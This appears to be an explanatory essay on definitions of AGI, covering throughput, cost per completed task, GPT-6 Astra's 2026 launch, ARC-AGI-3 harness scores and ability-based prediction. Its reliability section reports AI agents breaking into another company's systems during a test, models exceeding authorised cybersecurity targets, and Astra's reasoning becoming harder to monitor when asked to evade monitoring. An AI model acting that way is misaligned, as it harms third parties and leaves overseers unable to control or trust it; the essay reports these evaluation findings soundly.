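METR's time horizon measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. Two systems could therefore have the same horizon even if one finished a two-day task in ten minutes and the other took ten days. The horizon leaves out two other factors that affect throughput, how many copies of the system can run at once and what each attempt costs.

Whether a definition of AGI should include throughput depends on its purpose. A definition meant to predict economic effects needs it, because a brilliant system that could do only one task a year would change very little. A definition of intelligence as a property of a mind can leave it out, as Legg and Hutter's does. Some task-based definitions also leave it out. Sarma and colleagues mainly use AGI to mean systems that can do most economically valuable work "at or above human level", with no limit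 on time or price, but AI Impacts requires high-level machine intelligence to be cheaper than human workers. Writing a good press release for $1 million could count towards meeting Sarma and colleagues' definition but not AI Impacts'.

### Amodei's "powerful AI"

Dario Amodei of Anthropic gives figures for both speed and number of copies in his six-part definition of "powerful AI". He avoids the term AGI, which he calls imprecise and burdened with "sci-fi baggage and hype" (*Machines of Loving Grace*, October 2024). He repeated the definition in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Fortune (2026) covered in January.

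| Part | What the system must be able to do | Kind of requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing | Breadth and depth |
| Interfaces | Use everything a remote worker has, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and internet, with more skill than the most capable people | Breadth and depth |
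| Long tasks | Work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary | Coherence over time |
| Physical work | Control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, without having a body | Breadth |
| Copies and speed | Run as millions of copies on the computers that trained it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed | Throughput |
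| Cooperation | Have its copies work on unrelated tasks, or together as people would | Throughput |

The definition covers breadth, coherence over time and throughput, though Amodei doesn't use those names. The system has to satisfy every part, so a million fast copies of a mediocre model would not qualify.

The second part sets a much higher standard than the first. The first requires the system to beat a Nobel Prize winner in "most" fields, while the second requires it to exceed the most capable people at everything a remote worker can do. A system could be a better biologist than any laureate and still fail the second part because it negotiates worse than the best negotiators.

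The part about long tasks is unclear about whether the duration is the time a person would need or the time the system spends working. If a task takes a person three weeks, a system working at 10 to 100 times human speed might finish it in an afternoon. But if the system works for three weeks at that speed, it does 30 to 300 weeks (up to nearly six years) of human work. The second reading requires the system to stay coherent for far longer.

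The speed requirement is less demanding than it looks. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, Amodei says that AI systems already worked at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. They could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20. Larger models had tended to slow them down and better chips to speed them up, and the two effects had roughly cancelled out. But a system that reads and writes quickly doesn't necessarily finish work quickly. A model that writes 50 pages of reasoning to answer a question that a person could answer in a sentence may be no faster than the person.

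Amodei's figures for throughput are also loose. In the 2026 essay, he imagines a country of 50 million geniuses, although his definition requires only "millions" of copies. He writes that AI can work hundreds of times faster than people, but assumes that the country takes only ten mental actions for each of ours. One million copies at ten times human speed would match the raw pace of 10 million people, while 50 million copies at 100 times human speed would match 5 billion. The figures are best read as a rough indication that the workforce would be enormous.

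The definition doesn't set a price. Price matters because, as Amodei points out, people could still have paid work if AI did everything better but remained expensive at some tasks. Suppose a system is better than a clerk at both tax advice and filing, but the computers it runs on bring in far more money when used for tax advice. The firm will do better to use them for that and pay the clerk to file. Amodei thinks the human economy may therefore continue to make sense for a little while after powerful AI arrives, but he expects AI to become too cheap for this in the long run.

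### The superhuman coder

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, depends on a milestone called the "superhuman coder", which has a much more exact throughput requirement. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines it as an AI system that an AI company could use to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget. On average, each agent would complete the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

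The definition measures speed by the time needed to finish a task, and explicitly does not require the agents to write or think 30 times as fast. This avoids the problem with Amodei's figure. The definition covers the coding needed to carry out experiments in every researcher's area of expertise, but not the choice of experiments. The 5% is roughly the share of computing that Lifland and Jurkovic expect AI companies to use for automated research by then.

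The definition of a superhuman coder implies a price for the agents' work because it limits the share of computing they can use. Suppose a company has 200 research engineers and spends $10 billion a year on computing. To meet the definition, it must be able to run 6,000 agents for $500 million a year, or 5% of its computing budget, which is about $83,000 per agent. Each agent does the work of 30 of the company's best engineers, so the equivalent of a year of a top engineer's work costs about $2,800.

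But the price depends on the company. A rival with the same number of engineers but only $1 billion to spend on computing could afford about $8,300 per agent. If agents cost $50,000 a year to run, the same system would be a superhuman coder at the first company but not at the second. The second company could also get closer to the milestone by laying off engineers, since it would then need fewer agents. This makes the definition awkward as a description of the system itself, though it is reasonable for forecasting what one leading company could do with its own system.

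Lifland and Jurkovic treat throughput as a separate last step, which comes after a system can do the work at human cost and speed. Lifland's median estimate for this step was 6.9 months at the 2024 rate of progress, and Jurkovic's was 6 months. Jurkovic thought the first systems able to do the work would probably cost too much, and that their cost would have to fall by a factor of 10 to 100 before they were cheaper than an engineer. On METR's tasks in early 2025, which were much easier, AI systems were already about five times as fast as people on average. They were about 30 times cheaper on the median task but perhaps only 5 to 10 times cheaper on average, presumably because a few tasks used a lot of computing.

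In December 2025, Lifland added a correction. He had reasoned about speed and cost when he should have reasoned about speed and copies. Extra speed is worth more than extra copies, because many steps in a project can't start until earlier ones finish. He assumed that making workers s times as fast is worth as much as having s² times as many of them. The superhuman coder's speed and copies are then worth

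30² × 30 = 27,000

times as many ordinary workers, whereas simple multiplication gives 30 × 30, or 900. With this correction, Lifland's estimates for the last step became 0.7 or 1.9 years, depending on which past trend he used. The exponent of 2 is a modelling assumption, and it makes a thirtyfold difference here.

The same forecasting group has since moved to a milestone with no fixed speed or number of copies. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts an "Automated Coder", which can replace a company's entire coding staff. Many slow copies or a few fast ones could qualify if they got the same work done. In a 2026 update, the group describes the milestone as the point at which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This wording is looser, since a company might choose AI for its extremely cheap routine coding even if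 the hardest 5% of the work then went undone.

### Speed as an ability or a separate property

One of the ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition is speed at simple mental tasks. Its ten items are:

- searching for a target
- comparing stimuli
- reading
- writing
- basic arithmetic
- reacting to one expected signal
- reacting to one of several possible signals
- noticing subtle differences
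- judging which of two things has more of some attribute
- moving a pointer.

GPT-4 and GPT-5 both earned 3 of the 10 points. These scores are compatible with Amodei's estimate that AI systems read and write far faster than people, since reading and writing are only two of the 10 items.

Speed also affects scores for other abilities. Retrieval from long-term memory includes producing ideas and names quickly, visual processing includes scanning a complex scene quickly, and natural conversation requires replies without long delays. But none of these items measures how many jobs a system can finish in a day. A system that reads 100 times as fast as a person gets the same credit for speed as one that barely meets the standard, and running a million copies adds nothing to the score. Leaving out copies and cost fits a definition of human-level AI.

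Burnell and colleagues leave speed off their list of faculties because it depends partly on hardware. They accept that it is also partly cognitive, since someone who picks a good strategy or quickly sees that something they know is relevant will solve a problem sooner. But moving the same model to faster chips could raise its speed score under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, even though its answers would be the same. People can't change their brains in this way, so psychologists can treat speed as a trait of the person.

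The best argument for counting speed as an ability is that some tasks can't be done slowly. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which must identify a hazard in time to avoid it. Setting a time limit on those tasks would account for this. For other tasks, it seems better to report speed separately, along with the hardware and the price, as Burnell and colleagues' approach allows.

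### Successful work per day and cost per success

For tasks that don't depend on one another, a system's daily output is

successful tasks per day = copies × tasks attempted per copy × success rate.

The average cost of a success is

cost per success = price per attempt ÷ success rate.

If 100 attempts cost $2 each and 50 succeed, each success costs $4. *Diagon* (2026), a simulated labour market for AI agents, uses similar arithmetic to set rewards. It multiplies what a baseline model spends on a task by five, then divides by the task's success rate so that harder tasks pay more. Agents in the simulation spend about as much on deliberating over a small contract as over a large one, so single-task contracts were unprofitable, and the simulation sells tasks in batches of ten.

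The price of an attempt is less predictable than the formula suggests. AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that the number of tokens coding agents use varies widely between problems, and between repeated attempts at the same problem. Most of the cost comes from text the agents read rather than text they write. Because the price varies so much, a buyer needs the average over many attempts. If nine attempts cost $1 each and the tenth costs $31, the average is $4, although a typical attempt costs $1.

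Suppose an insurer has a large backlog of claims and can spend $1,000 a day on either System C or System D, which is weaker but much cheaper. Checking a claim takes a person half an hour and costs $20, and the insurer's ten checkers can check 160 claims a day.

| | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 10 | 50 |
| Claims attempted per copy per day | 20 | 40 |
| Success rate | 90% | 60% |
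| Price per attempt | $5 | $0.50 |
| **Without checking** | | |
| Successful claims per day | 180 | 1,200 |
| Cost per success | $5.56 | $0.83 |
| **With a person checking every claim** | | |
| Successful claims per day | 144 | 96 |
| Cost per success | $27.78 | $34.17 |

If no one checks the claims, D processes nearly seven times as many correctly as C, at about a seventh of the cost per correct claim. But it gets 800 claims wrong every day, and the insurer doesn't know which ones. If people check every claim, they can get through only 160 a day. Both systems can process more than that, so D's extra copies don't help, and C does better because more of its claims pass.

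D costs less per success than C if a check costs under $8.50, and more if a check costs over that. If a program could check the claims for a few cents, as automatic tests can for some software, D would still be cheaper. In GDPval, human review cancelled out nearly all of GPT-5's speed advantage.

D's advantage also depends on the backlog. If only 200 claims arrived each day, D would process 120 correctly and C would process 180. High throughput makes up for a low success rate only if there is enough work to do and someone can deal with the failures. A definition of AGI that rewarded throughput alone would rank D above C. Amodei, Lifland and Jurkovic avoid this by also setting a high standard of ability.

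### Is completed work getting cheaper?

Token prices have been falling, but estimates of how fast differ enormously. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) compares two ways of measuring the decline. A matched-model index tracks each AI model's posted price from month to month. A hedonic index estimates how the price of a given level of quality changes, using a statistical model of how price varies with quality.

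Suppose a company sells a model for $10 per million tokens, then releases a much better one at the same price without changing the old model's price. The matched-model index shows no change because neither model got cheaper, while the hedonic index falls because $10 now buys more capability.

Between January 2025 and July 2026, prices fell by about 7% a year when measured with matched-model methods. Adjusted for quality, they fell by nearly 40% a year, which is about seven times as fast on a logarithmic scale. Lifland and Jurkovic cite an earlier analysis by Epoch AI in which the price per token of reaching a fixed benchmark score typically fell fifty-fold a year, or 98%. The difference may be partly because the two analyses cover different periods, and partly because tracking the price of a fixed score gives a lot of weight to the cheapest model that can reach it.

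Neither figure gives the price of a completed task, which *The Price of Intelligence* treats as a separate question. That price is

price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate.

If a new model costs 39% less per token but uses twice as many tokens per attempt and raises the success rate from 50% to 60%, each completed task costs about 2% more on average.

Lifland and Jurkovic give one example in which the price per token overstates the fall in the cost of completed work, and another in which it doesn't reflect the fall at all. DeepSeek R1 roughly matched the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about a sixth of the price per token, but it used about twice as many tokens, so the same work cost about a third as much. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the original at about a tenth of the cost, although its price per token had not changed. Lifland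 considered this improvement unusually large and gave it less weight.

### Faster work and faster results

A huge increase in the number of tasks AI completes successfully may speed up results by much less. Amodei describes powerful AI as millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed, but he expects it to speed up biology only about tenfold, achieving 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that it could achieve a century of progress in one year, because cells take days to grow, animal experiments take months, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

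Suppose a 100-day project takes people 70 days of thinking and writing and 30 days of waiting for cells to grow. A system that did the thinking and writing 100 times as fast would finish the project in 30.7 days, only 3.3 times as fast overall. More copies of the system could run other projects at the same time, but they couldn't make these cells grow faster.

AI research has a similar limit. As coding gets faster, the AI Futures Project explains, a project increasingly has to wait for computing power to run its experiments. Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would give a company the equivalent of 27,000 times as many ordinary coders, but his median forecast was that the company's progress in algorithms would be only 8.5 times as fast. Jurkovic's median forecast was 5.5 times. Both forecasts have wide ranges, with Lifland's running from 2.5 to 40 times.

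This is a reason to be cautious about claims based on how much code AI writes. Amodei reports that some of the strongest engineers he has met now hand over almost all their coding to AI, which is a claim about activity. He also makes a claim about results, that this is already speeding up Anthropic's work substantially. The AI Futures Project wrote in December 2025 that it was still unclear how much AI was speeding up researchers' work. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, would rather extrapolate from regular, high-quality studies of how much AI speeds up coding than from time horizons, but he did not have the data.

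## GPT-6 Astra judged by each definition

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can operate a computer, write software and complete office tasks that take many steps. The company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

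Brockman didn't say which definition he meant. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report by The New Stack in which Brockman calls AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, referring to the old agreement with Microsoft. He also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and no test result could show whether a spiritual concept has been achieved.

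His colleagues were more reserved. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI's launch materials do not formally claim AGI. According to The Blaze's *OpenAI's newest model is all techies want* (2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki described Astra only as a milestone on the way to "personal AGI". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that Sam Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

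### The responses

On 6 September, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". He had said much the same about other systems in March, and his company sells the chips that train most leading models. Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus argued in a blog post, summarised in Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), that Astra still fell short of conventional definitions of AGI. He accepted that it had improved a lot in areas such as programming, but saw no evidence of general ability.

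The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) a week after Astra's launch. The review compares the public evidence on Astra with tests that researchers had already proposed. According to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, it concludes that the evidence does not yet support a claim of AGI. The review separates tests of Astra itself from results of earlier systems, from estimates, and from abilities for which the Society found no comparable test. This helps readers avoid filling a gap in Astra's record with a score from GPT-5.5 or treating the gap as a failure.

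Two Australian researchers told Information Age that they doubted the claim. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, said he would eat his hat if nobody found "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". Rebecca Johnson, of the University of Sydney, argued that no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge Astra against. Her objection is sound for Brockman's remark and for the phrase "generally smarter than humans", which she challenges by asking which humans, and smarter at what. It does not hold for every definition, since Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, for instance, lists its items and gives pass marks for many of them.

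The advisory firm Forrester was the most willing to agree with Brockman. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* applies a definition that the firm had published in August 2025, under which AGI is software that can pursue goals autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building software tools. Forrester expected it to arrive in four stages and concludes that Astra has reached the first, "competent" AGI. (Google DeepMind's Competent level is a different standard with the same name.)

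Forrester's verdict is more credible than Huang's because the firm wrote its criteria a year in advance. But its first stage requires a system to act effectively only "within a specific domain under close supervision", which leaves out both the autonomy and the range of domains in the firm's own definition. The first stage also includes carrying out related tasks over several days, and Forrester cites no evidence that Astra can do this.

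### What ARC-AGI-3 tests

Much of the argument concerned one benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, the latest in the series that began with Chollet's grid puzzles. It consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no preparation solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark launched in March 2026.

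The score depends on how many actions a system takes as well as whether it finishes. For each completed level, it is

(human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.

If a person needs 10 actions and a system needs 20, the system gets 25% for that level. Later levels count for more. A system could therefore score 62.7% by completing every level with about 26% more actions than the human baseline, or by completing fewer levels efficiently, so the score isn't the share of games solved. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes something closer to the second case. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even when it succeeded.

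Astra was most efficient with the harness that OpenAI's features support. It used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. How impressive this is depends on which people set the baseline. The Decoder described the baseline in March as the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's September account, based on about 500 members of the public, uses the median among players who completed the level, which is easier to beat.

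Counting actions does not account for financial cost. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed. Astra's best run cost $18,817 and covered only some of the 135 games, so it cost more than $139 per game.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra now meets that standard for one family of games, if efficiency means learning from few actions. The foundation is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and closed goals. Before anyone came close to a perfect score, the foundation had also said that one would not prove AGI.

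### One model, two scores

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to write, but not the reasoning behind its last move. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and compresses the record of the game when that gets too long.

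| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with no extra reasoning in OpenAI's harness than with maximum reasoning in the standard one, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the games it solved with both harnesses, Astra used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times as fast with OpenAI's.

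The gap distorts comparisons between models. Many reports, including TNW's launch coverage, compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement. OpenAI had already shown how much the harness affected Sol's performance in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game where no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

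### Is the harness part of the system?

ARC Prize had a good reason for its original rule against custom harnesses, which was to measure the model's intelligence rather than that of the engineers who built software around it. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a harness made by hand for the purpose, then 0% on an unfamiliar one.

That objection applies much less to Astra's 99.9%. OpenAI says that its settings don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3, and keeping track of one's own reasoning is useful in almost any long task. Doing so also brings the test closer to the conditions for the human players, who could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. According to The Decoder, OpenAI argues more generally that a benchmark always measures a model together with the technical setup around it. ARC Prize answered that fair comparisons require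 a common setup. Both points are right, and ARC Prize now publishes both scores. It still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

Burnell and colleagues would test a system with its built-in tools, so for them 99.9% is the more relevant score. Hendrycks and colleagues would be warier, since they regard long context as a workaround that can hide a lack of long-term memory. But remembering a plan from one move to the next mostly uses working memory, which their definition also scores. Their objection applies more strongly to a feature that OpenAI introduced with Astra in Codex, its coding product, which lets the model keep notes when its context window fills up and search earlier windows for details missing from the notes. This could help a great deal with a long software project without giving the model any lasting memory.

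A third harness, PRO-LONG, let Astra run code. Astra wrote maze solvers, planners and small software libraries for particular games. Forrester bases its claim that Astra can build its own tools on these libraries, but describes them alongside the 62.7% score, which came from a harness that didn't let Astra run code. ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no code interpreter. Burnell and colleagues' rule that people and AI should get the same tools would also prevent a direct comparison between these results and the human players' scores.

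None of the three setups tests whether playing today would make Astra play better next week. Forrester concedes that the learning "dies with the run" and says this barely meets its own criterion.

### Reliability and authorized scope

An employer who delegates work to an AI system needs to know how often it makes things up and whether it takes unauthorised actions. OpenAI reports large improvements on both. After its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test in July, OpenAI built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible cybersecurity task and checks whether it goes beyond the authorised target. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. In a separate set of computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, the rate of bad outcomes fell from 22% to 2.4%.

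OpenAI ran these tests itself, and each covers one kind of situation. The 0% in the cybersecurity test does not represent Astra's behaviour in general, since the rate of bad outcomes in the computer tasks was 1.8% even with an extra layer of automatic review. OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's when it asked the models to evade monitoring, which makes supervision less dependable. OpenAI later abandoned the planned release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

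Astra's measured rate of made-up answers, or hallucinations, depends heavily on the test. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* gives a rate of 4.2% on OpenAI's internal test and 51% on benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's test. Sol's rates were 12.2% and 92%, so Astra improved on both, but the tests clearly measure different things. Hendrycks and colleagues require a rate below 5% on a particular kind of factual quiz. Astra meets that threshold only on OpenAI's test, and neither test can replace the quiz.

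Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, also criticised OpenAI for changing figures after publication. The company briefly cut the 4.2% to 2.0%, then changed it back. It also reported 99.9% for ARC-AGI-3 after giving journalists a draft that said 98.6%. The ARC-AGI-3 change has a fairly innocent explanation. Both scores appear in ARC Prize's results, at different levels of reasoning effort, and OpenAI says it reports the best score at any level. But a customer who picks one of the six levels in advance won't always get the best result.

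Few definitions of AGI take much account of any of this. The faculties listed by Burnell and colleagues include monitoring one's own thinking and holding back an unsuitable response. Morris and colleagues include knowing when to ask for help. Amodei requires a system to ask for clarification when necessary, and the word "autonomous" in OpenAI's charter arguably excludes a system that someone has to watch constantly. Hendrycks and colleagues test for made-up facts but not for exceeding instructions. The Metaculus questions, Ngo's t-AGI and ARC-AGI-3 reward success at the task, so a system that broke into a stranger's server along the way could still pass.

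### The verdicts

In the table, "not tested" means that the results from OpenAI, ARC Prize and Artificial Analysis don't include the measurement a definition requires. It doesn't mean that Astra would fail or that nobody else has tested it.

| Definition | What it requires | Evidence on Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | No GDPval score from OpenAI; a lower rank than Sol on a version run by Artificial Analysis | Not tested |
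| AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence | Do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than workers | Astra is software and can't do physical tasks unaided | Not met |
| AI Impacts, full automation of labour | Machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply | No results for whole occupations | Not tested |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | No comparison with professionals across occupations | Not tested |
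| Cybernews poll | Match a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, some of them new | Human efficiency in unfamiliar games; 97.6% on very hard mathematics problems | Met, on a loose reading of "wide range" |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Pass four tests, including an Atari game | No result for the Atari game | Not tested |
| Metaculus, general AI | Pass four tests, including assembling a model car | No result for the model car | Not tested |
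| Morris and colleagues, Competent AGI | Reach the median of skilled adults on most tasks | No percentiles for a broad set of tasks | Not tested |
| Burnell and colleagues, human median throughout | Exceed the median adult on each of ten faculties | No cognitive profile | Not tested |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Score 100% across ten abilities | No AGI score | Not tested |
| Ngo's t-AGI | Beat most experts who have time t, on most cognitive tasks | No comparison with experts under a time limit | Not tested |
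| Amodei's powerful AI | Meet six requirements, including beating Nobel laureates in most relevant fields | Faster computer use than Sol; no comparison with laureates | Not tested |
| Superhuman coder | Run 30 agents per engineer, each 30 times as fast as the best one | Cheaper coding than Sol; no comparison with engineers | Not tested |
| ARC Prize | Acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human | Human efficiency in one family of games | Not tested beyond the games |
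| Forrester, first stage | Learn, collaborate and build tools in one domain under close supervision | Tools and learning within a session; unreliable collaboration | Met, in Forrester's judgment |

The charter's row is the most surprising, because OpenAI has its own test of paid work, GDPval, and left it out. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* calls the omission odd for a company announcing the dawn of AGI. The Artificial Analysis ranking doesn't fill the gap, because it compares models with one another, not with professionals. OpenAI did publish scores of 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests workflows across several applications. Business Standard reasonably treats such results as evidence of greater autonomy, but without human scores for comparison, they can't show that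 Astra outperforms people.

Evidence on speed and cost has the same limitation. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Astra's price per token is two and a half times Sol's. Live Science reports that Astra costs about 75% more per task on general tests, while TechRepublic cites OpenAI's figure of roughly 57% less per completed task on software engineering. None of these figures includes a comparison with wages, which is necessary to judge Astra by a definition that requires AI to be cheaper than people.

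Some of the untested definitions are easier to judge than others. Hendrycks and colleagues require a score of 100%, which includes points for remembering things from an earlier session with external tools switched off. Nobody has scored Astra, but it very probably falls short. Walsh's example of the eight-year-old would be enough to rule Astra out under any definition that requires all human cognitive abilities, but it would hardly affect the result under a definition that requires only "most" work.

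It is also hard to explain, under a definition based on broad ability, why AGI should have arrived with Astra. Astra scored 61.2 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines results from many tests, while Sol scored 60.9 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. Astra's large gains were in unfamiliar games, computer use, mathematics and cybersecurity, so anyone who dates AGI to 3 September has to give those abilities far more weight than the index does.

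## Whether ability scores and task results agree

Nobody could apply most definitions of AGI to GPT-6 Astra, because nobody had published the test results those definitions require. Ability scores would help if they predicted how well a system does at tasks outside the tests. An employer could then look up a model's scores, work out which abilities a job needs, and estimate how well the model would do the job without running a trial. Task-based and multi-dimensional definitions would also disagree less often, because a system's results under one type of definition would largely determine its results under the other.

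### Predicting answers from abilities

The most direct test so far rates questions by the abilities they demand, as Prunty and colleagues did for their profiles. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) provides rubrics for these ratings, which run from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. Eleven of its 18 scales cover mental abilities such as attention and logical reasoning, and five cover kinds of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need. For example, a puzzle about a girl who looks for her marble where she left it, unaware that someone has moved it, might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

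GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people. Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 language models on the questions. They defined a model's ability on each scale as roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, much as METR defines a time horizon.

An ability in this sense doesn't depend on the mix of easy and hard questions in a test. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science, based on about 3,785 questions on which no other demand was higher than the demand for that knowledge. It answered 62% of them correctly. If the test had included each of the hardest questions 500 times, that percentage would have fallen below 40%, but the ability would have stayed at 4.3.

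The simplest way to use such scores is to compare them with a question's demands. If a system's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and the question's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0, the system will probably fail because its second ability is too low. For better predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical model on each system's right and wrong answers, with only the 19 ratings of each question as input. They compared this with a language model they had trained to predict success from the question's text.

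The table gives the chance that each method rates a question the system got right as more promising than one it got wrong. Rating questions at random would score 0.5.

| Questions to predict | Using the 19 ratings | Using the text |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | Much lower |

The probabilities predicted from the ratings were also close to actual success rates, differing by about 1 percentage point on average for familiar tasks and 4 points for new benchmarks. An overall percentage can't distinguish between questions, because it gives every question the same chance of success.

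These results are good evidence that a question's demands help predict whether a system will answer it correctly. They are weaker evidence for ability profiles, because the best predictions came from each system's full record of answers rather than its 18 ability scores. Zhou and colleagues also found that six of the ratings predicted success almost as well as all 19, so the results give little support to this list of abilities. Part of the accuracy comes from the ratings for unusualness, length and guessing, which aren't abilities.

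The rating for length helps separate difficulty from quantity. A model that gets 97% of simple additions right will get all ten in a set right only 74% of the time (0.97^10), although the set needs no more mathematical ability than a single addition.

The accuracy of predictions for new benchmarks fell most for the reasoning models, which were the strongest in the study but have since been overtaken. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to having too few very hard questions. All the questions were text, and few required a system to interact with anyone or adapt to events. The study therefore doesn't show whether an ability profile could predict results on GDPval or the Remote Labor Index, where a task takes hours and ends with a finished piece of work.

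The ratings also raise a problem for definitions that use existing benchmarks to test single abilities. For example, one civil service exam is supposed to measure logical reasoning, but its questions also make considerable demands on nearly every other scale. A model could fail the exam because it lacks knowledge and get a lower reasoning score as a result.

Even so, abilities varied separately, which a single score would hide. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while training models to reason step by step improved logic, mathematics and, more surprisingly, understanding of other minds, though this last finding rests on only about 300 questions. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the same rubrics to study propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. An employer needs to know both, since a system that can stay within its instructions may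 still ignore them.

### The same test for people and machines

A memory score tells us something about a person because psychologists know what else people with that score can usually do. It means the same for a machine only if the test has measurement invariance, which means that it measures the same thing, on the same scale, in both groups. In a simple model,

expected score = a + b × ability,

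and both a and b must be the same for people and machines. Suppose a vocabulary test gives people 10 points for each level of verbal ability. Language models also gain 10 points per level, but they start with 30 extra points because they have seen so many dictionary entries in training. A person who scores 70 is at level 7, and a model with the same score is only at level 4.

Aguilera Briones raises this problem for Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. The long history of human intelligence testing shows that different examiners can repeat the procedure, but not that an adapted test measures the same property in a machine, or that memory, tools and prompts are comparable.

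If invariance fails, a percentile still accurately describes test results. But if a model scores higher than 70% of Burnell and colleagues' human sample on memory tasks, that score wouldn't show that it would also remember more than those people at work.

Zhou and colleagues avoid part of the problem by leaving out abilities they think reveal little about AI, including working memory and processing speed, which together make up a fifth of Hendrycks and colleagues' total. Zhou and colleagues' scales still depend on a human idea of what makes a question demanding. Models generally did worse as the rated demand rose, which suggests that this idea applies to models to some extent. But all 15 test-takers were language models, so the results can't show whether a person and a model with the same ability would succeed at the same questions.

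### What a single factor would show

Researchers have also looked for the abilities in machines' own results by applying factor analysis, the method behind the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, to the scores of many language models. Zhou and colleagues distrust the results because the factors change with the models in the sample, and they cite two analyses that found different factors only a few months apart. The population of models changes with every round of releases, much faster than the human population does.

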